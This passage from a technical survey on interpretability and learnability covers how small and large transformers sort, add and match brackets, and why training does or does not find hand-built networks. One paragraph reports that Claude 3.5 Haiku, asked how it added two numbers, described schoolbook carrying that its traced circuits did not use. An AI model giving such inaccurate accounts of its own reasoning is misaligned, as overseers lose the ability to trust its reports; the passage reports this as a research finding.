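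A programmer would keep a stack, adding each opening bracket and removing it when its partner arrives. An attention head could imitate this by attending to the last unmatched opening bracket, and earlier researchers had reported heads that did. Wen and colleagues considered two-layer transformers whose first layer gives only the type and depth of each bracket. Under a few technical conditions, such a network can make the best possible predictions at every length only if each matching pair satisfies a balance condition:

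s(q, open) − s(q, close) is the same for every closing bracket q

Here s(q, open) and s(q, close) are the attention scores that q gives to the pair's opening and closing brackets. If their difference is constant, so is the ratio of the two attention weights, and the network can set the values at the two positions so that their contributions always cancel. The condition is necessary because inserting matched pairs doesn't change which bracket should come next, but if the pairs didn't cancel, enough of them would outweigh the rest of the string.

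With a large enough feedforward part, the condition is also sufficient. Many attention patterns satisfy it, including one that gives every position equal weight. In the example, "[" and "]" cancel, which leaves "(" at depth 1 and "{" at depth 2, and the feedforward part can pick the deeper one. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, transformers with at least 97% accuracy typically didn't have stack-like attention. A researcher who looked only at attention patterns could easily conclude that these networks used unrelated methods, or no method at all.

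Every network that meets the theorem's conditions must make matching brackets cancel, so the theorem also contains a uniqueness result for that step. The networks can differ in almost everything else about their attention.

### How finely to tell mechanisms apart

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) offer a way to measure whether two networks share a mechanism without first describing it. They make variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect how it does the task. They check whether a network's internal values resemble those of its own variant more than those of the other network. If the two networks work the same way, neither the variant nor the other network should be consistently closer, and the score is near 1. If the variant is always closer, the score is 0.

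They tried this on hand-written transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four designs sorted the list in different ways, and two counted. The score distinguished all six designs, but it averaged 0.43 between different sorting designs and only 0.01 between sorting and counting ones. So there are six mechanisms at one level of detail and two at another. Similarly, the two algorithms that Gatmiry and colleagues found differ in detail, but both sort. Sun and Toneva define an interpretation relative to a chosen level of detail because they found that a definition without one gives absurd results.

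On the task of completing a sentence with the right person's name, scores on the same measure averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family of language models and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but 0.13 between the two families. Sun and Toneva conclude that for this task, researchers could study Pythia-160M instead of a model with 2.8 billion parameters. However, the method relied on earlier studies to identify which parts of each model matter for the task, so it can't yet replace such studies.

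The right level of detail depends on what someone wants to predict. The description "combines several circles" fits both the Clock and the Pizza network and correctly predicts that removing circles can reduce accuracy, but it doesn't predict that the Pizza network has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of a circle. Someone who wants to know which sums a larger model will get wrong needs a more detailed description, and at that level the evidence for a single mechanism is much weaker.

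## What networks with spare capacity learn instead

We can test the transfer premise directly by training a network that is larger than its task requires and looking inside it for the smaller network's mechanism. Gatmiry and colleagues did this by training transformers with two attention layers to sort lists of numbers, a task for which one layer is enough.

### The layer that some networks ignore

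The input is a list of 16 different whole numbers between 1 and N, followed by a separator. The network must write the numbers from smallest to largest, so at each step it has to find the next number above the one it just wrote. Each network had one attention head per layer and no positional encodings. Every run used the same random training lists in the same order, so only the initial weights differed.

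Once the trained networks could sort 16 numbers perfectly, Gatmiry and colleagues removed the second attention layer. Some networks still sorted perfectly, and the others got almost every list wrong. Removing the first attention layer broke sorting in all of them. A network is single-stage if it can sort without the second attention layer and two-stage if it needs both.

When the initial weights in both layers had the same typical size, 26 of 100 networks were two-stage. Making the second layer's initial weights 30% larger raised this to 100, and making the first layer's 20% larger lowered it to zero. A plausible explanation is that larger initial weights in one layer produce larger changes early in training, so that layer learns the task before the other becomes useful.

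Extra width made networks less likely to use their extra layer, possibly because wider networks can tell numbers apart more easily. At N = 256, every network with an embedding dimension of 32 was two-stage, and none with a dimension of 80 was.

A single-stage network differs slightly from a one-layer transformer with an idle layer on top, because the ablation left the second feedforward part in place. Gatmiry and colleagues trained one-layer networks separately, and these failed on long lists just as the single-stage networks did. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the two kinds of network use the same mechanism.

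### How the two kinds of network sort

Suppose a network that sorts numbers has just written 250, and the next numbers in order are 262 and 290. In a single-stage network, most of the attention usually goes to 262, but some goes to 290 and other larger numbers. On average, about 3.6 numbers each get more than 4% of the attention. Sometimes a wrong number gets the most attention and the network still writes the right one, so the feedforward parts probably pick the answer out of the mixture.

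In a two-stage network, only about 1.5 numbers get that much weight in either layer. The first layer attends mostly to the right number about 86% of the time, and the second about 99.5%. Gatmiry and colleagues think the first layer gives the second an upper limit. If the first layer attends to 290, the second only has to search between 250 and 290, where it finds 262.

To test this, they forced the first layer to attend to a number of their choice. The second layer then usually favoured a number between 250 and the chosen one. The favoured number rose with the chosen number, then levelled off at about 300.

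The layers' roles also depend on the gap between one number and the next. When the gap is 1, most two-stage networks still give the correct answer without the second attention layer. At larger gaps, the first layer attends more to the separator and to numbers the network has already output, neither of which can be the answer. Redirecting the first layer's direct contribution to the output had almost no effect once the gap reached 20, while redirecting the second layer's attention nearly always changed the answer.

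### Why the larger solution sorts longer lists

The average gap in a sorted list of K numbers is (N + 1)/(K + 1). With N = 256, this is about 15 for 16 numbers, 4 for 64 numbers and exactly 1 for 256. A network trained on lists of 16 rarely has to separate numbers that are close together, but on longer lists it must do so constantly. At eight times the training length, an average of 8.7 numbers each receive more than 4% of the weight in the first layer of a single-stage network, compared with 3.1 in a two-stage network. When trained on lists of 16 or more numbers, two-stage networks sorted lists of up to 256 almost perfectly.

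The single-stage networks have this weakness even at the length they were trained on. On lists of 32 consecutive numbers, single-stage networks trained at that length got only 89% of the numbers right, while the two-stage networks got them all right. Random sampling almost never produces such a list, so ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the difference.

The pattern reverses when the task is to find the smallest number in a list, with the single-stage networks doing better on longer lists. These lists can contain duplicates, and N is 4,096. The two-stage networks perform poorly when many numbers are close to the minimum, which happens more often as lists grow, but they do better than the single-stage networks on some inputs that contain duplicates.

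Duplicates are hard because attention adds up over copies. If the minimum has score a₁ and each of n copies of the next number has score a₂, the minimum gets more total weight than the copies only if

exp(a₁) > n·exp(a₂), or a₁ − a₂ > ln n

With eight copies, the difference in scores must be more than 2.1, and the second layer may help produce it. But longer lists also contain more duplicates, so this account explains the reversal only if crowding near the minimum causes more errors than duplication does.

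On a third task, repeatedly subtracting the largest coin that fits into the remaining sum, networks that relied more on the second layer tended to do better on longer inputs. The two types were much less distinct here, and many networks fell somewhere between them.

### Spare heads and deeper networks

Sorting long lists doesn't require two attention layers, because one-layer transformers with two heads also did it well. When Gatmiry and colleagues gave two-layer networks a second head in each layer, even the single-stage ones succeeded. The failures on long lists in the one-head experiments came from having only one head, but Gatmiry and colleagues don't explain why a second head fixes them.

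The networks also used spare heads differently from spare layers. In one-layer networks with two heads, either head alone was large enough to do the task at the training length. But removing one head from any of the 20 networks eliminated most of that network's accuracy. An ablation can therefore show that a trained network depends on a part even when the task can be done without it.

Four-layer networks were further from the minimum. When the initial weights were the same size in every layer, each of the 50 networks needed two, three or four attention layers. When Gatmiry and colleagues made the initial weights smaller in the later layers, 14 networks used only the first attention layer. The split between layers by gap size didn't carry over neatly to the deeper networks, so a two-layer sorter is a poor guide to how a four-layer one works.

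### One more layer in a small adder

Addition allows comparisons over a much wider range of sizes. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, studied a one-layer transformer that adds five-digit numbers, starting with the most significant digit of the answer. It has three attention heads, and for a digit in the middle of the answer they do the following:

- one adds the two digits in the same column and ignores any carry
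- one checks whether the column to the right produces a carry or adds up to exactly 9
- one checks whether the column after that produces a carry

The results can combine in 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 ways. The feedforward part probably stores the right digit for each combination, though Quirke and Barez didn't test this directly.

Liu assumed this three-column shortcut when he calculated how often such a network would be right. As expected with this shortcut, the network can add 45 and 55 but is unreliable on 445 + 555, where the carry from the units passes through two columns that each add up to 9.

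A second network with a different random seed, training algorithm and answer format used essentially the same method. Quirke and Barez infer that transformers converge on one algorithm for addition, but two one-layer networks are weak evidence for such a general claim. A later paper, *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024), describes a two-layer network that classifies each column by whether it produces a carry, would pass one on, or does neither. The network combines the results across all columns before it writes the first digit, as 445 + 555 requires. It still adds each column separately, but this method replaces the three-column window.

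### How language models add two numbers

Pretrained language models learn addition from ordinary text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four of these models, with 6 to 70 billion parameters. In Llama3-8B, about 200 hidden units in each of the later layers were enough to answer most short arithmetic questions. Each unit responds to a simple pattern and raises the scores of some possible answers. For 226 − 68, for example, one unit is active because the result lies between 150 and 180. Others respond to features such as an even first number. No single unit determines the answer, but together they give 158 the highest score.

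They call this a "bag of heuristics" and argue that it is neither an algorithm nor memorization. They removed all the units of one type and tested the model on questions that fit that type's pattern. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, a larger drop than on other questions. This is good evidence that the units matter, although the researchers chose the types by looking at the units' activity, so other groupings might work as well.

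Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, gave a more orderly account of two of the same models and a close relative of a third. Numbers from 0 to 99 lie on a generalized helix, made up of a line and four circles. For a number a, its coordinates are

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The model builds such a helix for each of the two numbers, then one for their sum. For 36 + 59 = 95, the neighbouring answers 94 and 95 are only 3.6 degrees apart on the circle with T = 100, so they are easy to confuse. They are 36 degrees apart when T is 10, and on opposite sides of the circle when T is 2. The circle with T = 100 gives the approximate size of the answer, and the circles with smaller T determine the exact number.

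To test whether the model uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted these nine coordinates to GPT-J's internal values and pasted the fitted version into another run. It restored the right answer nearly as well as the original values did. They conclude that the models use the Clock algorithm, but they couldn't find the step that combines the two helices, and that step is the main difference between Clock and Pizza. Their evidence is much stronger for what the model represents before and after the addition than for how it adds.

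In 2025, circuit tracing of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, showed a similar split between size and exact digits. Circuit tracing approximates a model with more readable units, called features, and maps how they affect one another. For 36 + 59, one path combines "near 36" with "near 60" to get a sum near 92. A parallel path combines a final 6 with a final 9 to get a final 5. Together, the paths give 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5. When the model was asked how it got the answer, its reply described carrying the 1, as taught in school.

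| Account | Approximate size | Exact digits |
|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | Units active for a range of answers | Units active for features such as evenness |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | The line and the circle with T = 100 | The circles with T = 2, 5 and 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | "The sum is near 92" | "The sum ends in 5" |

The accounts overlap. Nikankin and colleagues count a unit that is active when the answer is even as a heuristic, but its activity is also a wave with a period of 2. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the activity of GPT-J's important units with sums of such waves and kept about 75% of the performance. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether so many partial rules count as one algorithm.

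*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) argues that carrying is essential to addition, so the circuits found so far may be incidental to how models get their answers. That seems too strong as a general argument, since alexlitz's 36-parameter transformer adds ten-digit numbers without detecting a carry.

None of these studies isolates the effect of size. The small adders take one digit per token, whereas the Llama models take any number up to 999 as a single token, so they process 36 as one unit and have no digit columns to align. Nikankin and colleagues warn that models that process single digits might work differently.

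How a model reads numbers also seems to affect its errors on longer sums. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested three 2025 models, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two kinds of error made up between 63% and 92% of each model's total. In the first, the model misaligned one of the numbers, often in a pattern that repeated with the number's length, as multi-digit tokens might produce. In the second, it carried when a column added up to 9 or failed to carry when one added up to 10.

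These errors mostly fitted a model in which each borderline column goes wrong independently with probability p, so a sum with n borderline columns is right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 1%, a sum with 20 borderline columns would be right 82% of the time. *Close enough?* (2026) describes the idea of an approximate carry signal that noise sometimes pushes over a digit boundary. Such a signal would produce errors like these, whereas a three-column window would fail reliably on long chains of carries.

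### The same parts in a different arrangement

The best argument for transfer is that periodic representations of numbers appear in networks of very different sizes. Ganesan's five-parameter adder scores digits around a circle, while small networks trained on modular addition and language models with billions of parameters use several circles.

However, finding the same periods in two models is weak evidence by itself. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every language model they examined. They found the same peaks in a count of how often each number occurs in text, probably because people write round numbers more often.

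A peak also doesn't guarantee that the last digit is easy to read off. Suppose we place a number with last digit r and remaining digits m at position r + Bm on a line. If B is tiny, numbers with the same last digit sit close together. If B is 3, numbers with different last digits are mixed together, but the peak at period 10 is just as strong. Fu and colleagues observed this in two networks trained on the same text. A linear probe for the last digit scored 85 on a transformer, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The probe did no better than chance on an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, even though the LSTM had a larger peak.

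Interventions give much stronger evidence that a model uses these parts, and they also provide the best case against transfer. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?". The model represents the months on a circle, and small networks learn to add on circles, so an obvious guess is that Llama moves six places around its circle.

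The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, as in ordinary arithmetic, then converts 14 to February. It does the addition in layer 18, using circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and the answer's place on the circle of months can be detected only in later layers. When Feucht and colleagues pasted internal values from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they pasted values from a question about months into an addition problem, it output the ordinary sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time.

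Just 28 hidden units in that layer do most of this computation for months, weekdays, hours and plain addition. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other units in the layer reduced it only to 86%. The units form one group for each period, and each group computes the sum modulo its period. A researcher who knew the small modular adders would recognize these groups, but would also expect a group with a period of 12, which doesn't exist.

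The difference also affects which questions the model gets wrong. In 63% of the month questions it answered incorrectly, the pasted values still gave the right sum, such as 30 for "twenty months after October". The model could add but often failed to convert the result into a month. A network that moved around a circle of 12 places would not need this conversion. These results come from one model, and Feucht and colleagues did not work out how it does the conversion.

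### Three reasons for the difference

Spare capacity by itself can lead networks to use their layers differently. Some of the sorting networks used a layer that others ignored, and neither other tasks nor other data can explain this, because each network had one task and the training data was the same for every set of initial weights. Spare capacity also allows redundancy. In the models that Nikankin and colleagues studied, removing one type of heuristic usually left others that supported the same answer. A network near the minimum size would have little room for such overlap.

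Training data can favour a different mechanism even when the size of the network is fixed. Fu and colleagues trained one transformer on ordinary text and another on text in which they had replaced every number with a random one, preserving only how often each number appeared overall. The periodic peaks remained, but a probe could no longer read the last digit. What the network learned about numbers therefore depended on the text around them. A contest entry trained only on sums gets no such information, and its training data probably contains far more long carries than ordinary text does.

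Shared parts are a more basic problem for the transfer premise, because the problem would remain even if training always found the smallest network. For months alone, the smallest network might well use a circle with 12 places. But a model that already has to add ordinary numbers needs only a way to turn sums into months, and it can reuse the same addition for weekdays and hours. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 also helps to predict the year in a journal citation, where the model in effect adds the volume number to the year before the journal began. Replacing that feature with the one for 9 plus 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. The smallest network for many tasks together may therefore not contain the smallest network for any one of them.

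## What training finds among the networks that could work

The learnability premise is that ordinary training reaches networks that use a construction's mechanism. If this is true, we can infer from the construction what trained networks probably do, not just what some network could do. Researchers have tested the premise by writing correct weights by hand and checking whether training finds those weights, or any others that work.

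### Minimal networks for the Game of Life

Conway's Game of Life takes place on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are. Let N be the number of living neighbours, let c be 1 if the cell itself is alive and 0 if not, and let s = 2N + c. The cell is alive at the next step exactly when s is 5, 6 or 7. Three ReLU units can detect this:

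h₁ = ReLU(s − 4)
h₂ = ReLU(s − 7)
y = ReLU(h₁ − 4h₂)

The output y is 1, 2 or 3 when s is 5, 6 or 7, and 0 otherwise. The second unit cancels the first, as in the XOR network that counts ones.

Springer and Kenyon (2020), in *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, worked out weights for a 25-parameter network of this shape. They call it minimal for ordinary feedforward networks with ReLU units, and mention that a reviewer found a smaller design of another type. They then trained 64 copies from random weights, on a million boards each, and only three learned the rule. The success rate passed 50% when the hidden layers were three times as wide, with 85 parameters in total. None of the minimal networks learned to predict two steps ahead, and passing 50% on that task took four times the width. For three steps or more, even 24 times the width was not enough.

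The successes were also fragile. Flipping the sign of one starting weight in a successful run made training fail about 20% of the time. Retraining a finished solution after flipping the sign of one weight failed about 90% of the time.

Springer and Kenyon explain this with an idea from Frankle and Carbin's *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018). Some large networks contain subnetworks, often 10–20% of the full size or less, that reach the same accuracy when trained alone from their original starting weights but do far worse when trained from new random ones. A large network may therefore be easier to train because it contains more subnetworks, which makes it more likely that one has good starting weights. This would support the transfer premise, since the part of the network that computes the answer could be as small as the minimal network. But Springer and Kenyon checked only whether their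 wide networks gave the right answers, not which parts produced them.

A later reply, *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics* (Ahmed and Davis, 2026), suggests that much of the difficulty came from using ReLU. Ahmed and Davis kept the minimal architecture but changed the hidden units' activation function.

| Function in the hidden units | Trained parameters | Runs that learned the rule |
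|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 25 | 0 of 16 |
| Leaky ReLU (a small fixed slope for negative inputs) | 25 | 4 of 16 |
| SiLU (a smooth relative of ReLU) | 25 | 15 of 16 |
| Square, x² | 25 | 15 of 16 |
| PReLU (an adjustable slope for negative inputs) | 23 | 128 of 128 |
| Quadratic with adjustable coefficients | 29 | 128 of 128 |

In the last two rows, some ordinary weights stayed at their random values, and training adjusted the functions instead.

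Ahmed and Davis suspect a mismatch between ReLU, which never falls as its input rises, and a rule that needs a response in the middle of a range. That can't be the whole explanation, because a leaky ReLU never falls either, yet with a slope of 0.25 it succeeded in 59% of 128 runs. A plain ReLU unit also passes back no training signal when its input is negative, which may matter just as much.

The smallest network that trains reliably depends on the training recipe, as it did for the trained adders, so the extra width needed to learn a task isn't fixed.

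### A correct network that training would abandon

Training usually failed to find a correct network for the Game of Life. Training can also score a correct network worse than an incorrect one.

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, studied strings of a's followed by the same number of b's. They set the weights of a small LSTM by hand so that it counts up for each a and down for each b. It was right on every test string, up to 1,500 a's. The best LSTM they trained first failed at 73 a's. Its training strings had at most 21 a's, and its validation strings had at most 71.

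Lan and colleagues generated the strings at random, with each a followed by another a with probability 0.7. The hand-built network predicts exactly this probability. But the longest training string has 21 a's, so in the training data a b always follows the 21st a. A network that predicts b with certainty at that point gets a better training score than the correct network. Training that started from the correct weights would therefore move away from them.

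The usual remedy is to add a penalty for large weights, based on the sum of their absolute values (L1) or the sum of their squares (L2). Neither penalty made the correct network an optimum. They also don't account for the information in a weight's decimal places. Lan and colleagues instead tried minimum description length (MDL), which adds the bits needed to write down the network to the bits needed to encode the data using its predictions. In their encoding, a weight of 2/5 takes 13 bits and a weight of 377/1000 takes 41. L1 and L2 penalise the second slightly less because it is smaller.

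With the MDL score, the hand-built network was an optimum, at least in the two-dimensional slices examined around it. But this score changes in jumps as the weights vary, so gradient-based training can't minimize it.

*A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) extends the experiment to more tasks. Every network that started from a correct solution and trained with L1 or L2 regularization ended up with a higher test error, while MDL tended to preserve or simplify the solution. The paper suggests that when gradient descent generalizes well, it may do so because it never fully minimizes the training objective.

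The problem is less serious for tasks with one right answer per input, such as addition, because a correct network can bring the training error almost to zero. A wrong network could then have a lower total loss only if its penalties were smaller.

### Why parity is hard to learn

One attention head and a large enough feedforward part can compute parity at any fixed length, so no lower bound explains why ordinary transformers fail to learn it on short strings. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained four-layer transformers on 65,536 examples of 8-bit strings. Only 256 such strings exist, so a small table of answers would be enough to solve the task. Yet accuracy on the training examples was only 49.7% to 59.1% across five random seeds.

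The leading explanation concerns sensitivity, the number of single-bit changes to a string that would change the answer. For the parity of N bits, sensitivity is always N. For majority, which asks whether more than half the bits are ones, it is 0 on most strings, because changing one bit can change the answer only when the numbers of ones and zeros are nearly equal. Majority's average sensitivity grows only as √N.

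In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) proved that a transformer that computes a highly sensitive function must be in a very steep part of the loss landscape, where a small change in the weights greatly increases the error. Suppose a transformer averages 100 bits. Flipping one bit moves the average by 0.01, say from 0.50 to 0.51, and for parity this must reverse the answer. The later parts of the network therefore have to amplify tiny differences, and they amplify errors too. If a slight change in the weights shifts every average by 0.01, a parity network gets every string wrong, while a majority network gets only the 8% of strings with exactly 50 ones wrong.

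In earlier experiments, the loss landscape got steeper for parity as the strings got longer but didn't change significantly for majority. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) builds on this by linking the difficulty of parity to the feedforward part of the network, whose output has to rise and fall repeatedly as the number of ones increases.

Steep solutions are hard to find and hard to stay in, but the theorem describes solutions, not the path that training takes. Liu, Ash and colleagues managed to train transformers to compute parity on 100-bit strings. Their networks had to give the parity after every bit, so each string also contained much easier problems, such as the parity of its first two bits. That may be why they succeeded where Altabaa and colleagues, who trained on only one answer per string, failed.

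Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, asked how much of the space of possible weights computes parity. They proved that a transformer with random weights almost certainly has, for all long enough inputs, at least

N^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5)

strings with a sensitivity of 0, where D is its width and L its number of layers. Parity has no such strings. The weights that compute it at every length therefore occupy zero volume, and random initialization will miss them.

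This reflects a bias in transformers and not just a shortage of sensitive functions, since about 37% of functions chosen at random have no string of sensitivity 0.

The result is less useful at practical lengths. For a width of 64 and two layers, the formula gives N^10.75, which exceeds the number of strings until N reaches 65, so the theorem has no effect at shorter lengths. The theorem also applies to repeating the first bit, a task where every string has sensitivity 1, yet Kövér and colleagues found that transformers learn it reliably at moderate lengths. Zero volume therefore doesn't imply that training will fail, because training moves the weights in a chosen direction rather than sampling them at random.

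### Short programs and longer inputs

Researchers use the RASP languages to try to predict what transformers learn. RASP is a small programming language that Weiss and colleagues introduced in 2021, with operations that mirror the parts of a transformer. C-RASP, a later variant by Yang and Chiang, restricts programs to counts and true-or-false values. Programs can move information between positions only by counting how many positions so far satisfy some condition.

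This C-RASP program, lightly rewritten in words, checks whether a string of brackets is balanced:

- opens(i) = the number of "(" up to position i
- closes(i) = the number of ")" up to position i
- broken(i) = true if closes(i) is greater than opens(i)
- breaks(i) = the number of positions up to i where broken is true
- balanced(i) = true if opens(i) = closes(i) and breaks(i) = 0

On the string "())(" it gives:

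| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ( | ) | ) | ( |
| opens | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| closes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| breaks | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| balanced | no | yes | no | no |

The totals of opening and closing brackets match at the end, but the program rejects the string because it closed a bracket too early, at position 3. An attention head that spreads its weight evenly gives each count divided by the position i, which is enough to compare two counts. The same program works at every length. No C-RASP program computes parity, because the language can't count modulo 2.

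Zhou and colleagues (2023) conjectured that if a short program in a related language, RASP-L, solves a task at every length, then a transformer trained on short inputs will tend to be right on longer ones. Huang and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*. Their proof assumes an idealized learner that is given every input up to some length and picks the least complex transformer that fits them all. If a program in a suitable form of C-RASP solves the task, the transformer it picks is also right on longer inputs, once that length is large enough.

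Gradient descent doesn't search for the least complex network, so the theorem makes the conjecture more plausible without proving it. Other learnability results idealize training in different ways.

Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026), in *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity*, estimate how many examples it takes to learn a C-RASP task. Their learner guesses all the weights at random, checks whether the network fits the training examples, and guesses again if it doesn't. A wide transformer contains the program's narrow one if M of its weights have the right values. If each weight has Q possible values, the number of examples needed for an error rate below ε is roughly

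(M · log Q)/ε

For a fixed program, M grows in proportion to the number of layers times the width, whereas the total number of weights grows with the square of the width. But finding a network could take around 16¹⁰⁰⁰ guesses when M = 1,000 and Q = 16. The network the learner finds doesn't have to contain the program, because the theorem guarantees only that the network will usually be right on inputs like those in training.

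Davidovich and Ringel (2026), in *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers*, study training in the limit of infinite width. They count a task as captured if a transformer trained on small inputs needs only a few more examples to handle larger ones, a number that grows with the logarithm of the input size. They prove that infinitely wide transformers can't capture tasks that take much more than T³ steps for inputs of size T, or T² steps under a further assumption. In their experiments, transformers captured induction, sorting and, on average, matching a three-token string. They didn't capture shortest paths or maximum flow through a network, although both fall within the bound.

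### Turning trained transformers into programs

A transformer that handles long inputs well might still not be running anything like a short program. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* by converting trained networks into code.

They trained small GPT-2-style transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of 51 to 150. Their method first rewrites a network as an equivalent program in D-RASP, a language they designed, with a separate variable for every path information can take through the layers. This translation is exact if the network still works when a fixed linear operation replaces each layer normalization. The program is usually very long. A one-layer network with four heads gives 56 lines, and a four-layer one gives more than 16 million.

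The second step simplifies the program by removing parts that barely affect the network's predictions. It works in stages so that it never has to write out the full program. It then tries to replace the remaining learned matrices and feedforward parts with simple operations from a library, such as "attend where the key equals the query". Decompilation succeeds if the resulting program makes the same predictions as the network, at every scored position, on at least 90% of random inputs of up to 150 symbols. The method selects the shortest program that passes.

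| Type of task | Networks that handled longer inputs | Networks that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic (copying, sorting, counting and so on) | 8 tasks, all decompiled | 3 tasks, none decompiled |
| Formal languages | 14 languages, 9 decompiled | 3 languages, none decompiled |

Several of the programs are familiar. The one for copying a string without repeated symbols is the predecessor circuit for the induction task. The evidence for it is better than the evidence for induction heads in large language models, because it covers the steps of the computation as well as where the heads attend. In the sorting program, a feedforward operation picks the next number out of the mixture that attention collects, much as seemed to happen in the single-stage sorting networks.

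For finding the most frequent character in a string, the one-layer and four-layer networks both reduced to equivalent three-line programs, even though their unsimplified versions differed hugely. This is direct evidence of the same mechanism at two sizes, although both networks are small. But Huang and colleagues extracted two different programs for copying strings in which no pair of neighbouring symbols repeats. One uses a feedforward operation to record triples of symbols, and the other uses only attention.

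A program can reach a 90% match and still miss something important. For example, a column-by-column adder that drops the longest carries would easily pass this test.

Failure to decompile is much weaker evidence than success. Huang and colleagues read it as a sign that networks which fail on longer inputs use tangled mechanisms with no short program, but decompilation can fail for other reasons. The network may depend on its layer normalization in a way that no linear operation can imitate. This happened with brackets nested up to three deep, although the method worked for depths of two, four and twelve. A feedforward part may combine its inputs in ways the method can't separate. The pruning may also miss a short program that exists. One or more of these problems may explain why decompilation failed for five languages where the networks handled longer inputs.

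The test also puts the other networks at a disadvantage because it includes inputs of up to 150 symbols, while training stopped at 50. A network could run a clean program on inputs of the lengths it was trained on, but fail the test because its positional encodings make it behave erratically on longer ones. Huang and colleagues did find that pruning usually achieved little in these networks even with the layer normalization left in place, so changing the layer normalization isn't the only obstacle. Repeating the test only on inputs of up to 50 symbols would be more informative.

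### When the training data decide

Sometimes the same architecture can learn either the algorithm or a shortcut, depending on the data. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied a network that has to decide whether a path connects each pair of nodes in a graph.

The theory covers a simplified transformer in which each layer's output is stored alongside the earlier values instead of being added to them. The input is a table A with a 1 for each pair of nodes that share an edge and for each node paired with itself. Multiplying A by itself gives positive entries for all pairs within two steps of each other. An attention layer multiplies three copies of its input together, so one layer can connect nodes three steps apart, two layers nine steps and L layers 3ᴸ steps. Ye and colleagues proved that 3ᴸ is the exact limit if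 no weights are negative. Whatever those weights are, the network fails on some graph with two nodes 3ᴸ + 1 steps apart.

The same network can also learn the heuristic that two nodes with many neighbours are probably connected. This is often true in random graphs, but it fails when the two nodes are in separate clusters whose nodes all have many neighbours.

Suppose a two-layer network trains on a graph where two connected nodes are 12 steps apart. The network can follow paths of at most nine steps, so it can reduce its error on this pair only by strengthening the heuristic. Pairs with no path between them weaken the heuristic, because it wrongly treats some of them as connected. Ye and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that the heuristic disappears if enough of the training graphs are within the network's limit and grows if too many are beyond it.

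Experiments on standard two-layer transformers tested the prediction. Networks trained on random 20-node graphs were almost perfect on new random graphs, but got almost none of the graphs made of two separate ten-node chains completely right. Those chains are exactly nine steps long, so the networks had the capacity to solve them. Adding layers did not help, but a network retrained without the graphs that had distances above nine handled the chains.

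The training graphs shouldn't be too easy either. One-layer networks, whose limit is three steps, learned to follow short paths but not longer ones when their training graphs had distances of at most two. Including a small share of graphs beyond the limit in training did no harm.

This links a size limit to learning much more directly than most lower bounds do. It requires knowing the exact limit, because a bound that only describes how capacity grows with depth cannot be used to identify which graphs to remove.

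### A small construction that training recovers

Researchers can also build much of the algorithm into the architecture. Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, designed a 280-parameter transformer that evaluates logical expressions such as

((1 or 0) and (not 0))

The network runs the same layer repeatedly. On each pass, it counts brackets to find the most deeply nested parts, evaluates them all at once and writes the results back. The first pass turns the example into (1 and 1), and the second gives 1. The network stops when no brackets remain. Ito and colleagues proved that this works for expressions of any depth.

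When trained from random weights on expressions nested one or two levels deep, the architecture converged for nine of ten seeds, and the resulting networks were right on every test expression with 3 to 30 levels. Larger versions did equally well on arithmetic modulo 10 and on finding maximums, minimums and medians in nested lists. Standard transformers that also reuse one layer could fit the training expressions but scored only 50% to 61% on logical expressions with three levels, where guessing would score 50%.

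The trained networks had exactly the same bracket-counting weights as the hand-built design, but their attention weights often differed, so even here training didn't always produce the intended network.

This clearly demonstrates learnability, but for a very specialized type of network. The running bracket count, the search for the deepest level, the separation of subexpressions and the stopping rule are fixed parts of the architecture and don't count towards the 280 parameters. Ito and colleagues note that the design doesn't directly support long addition with carries.

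### Testing the theories against trained networks

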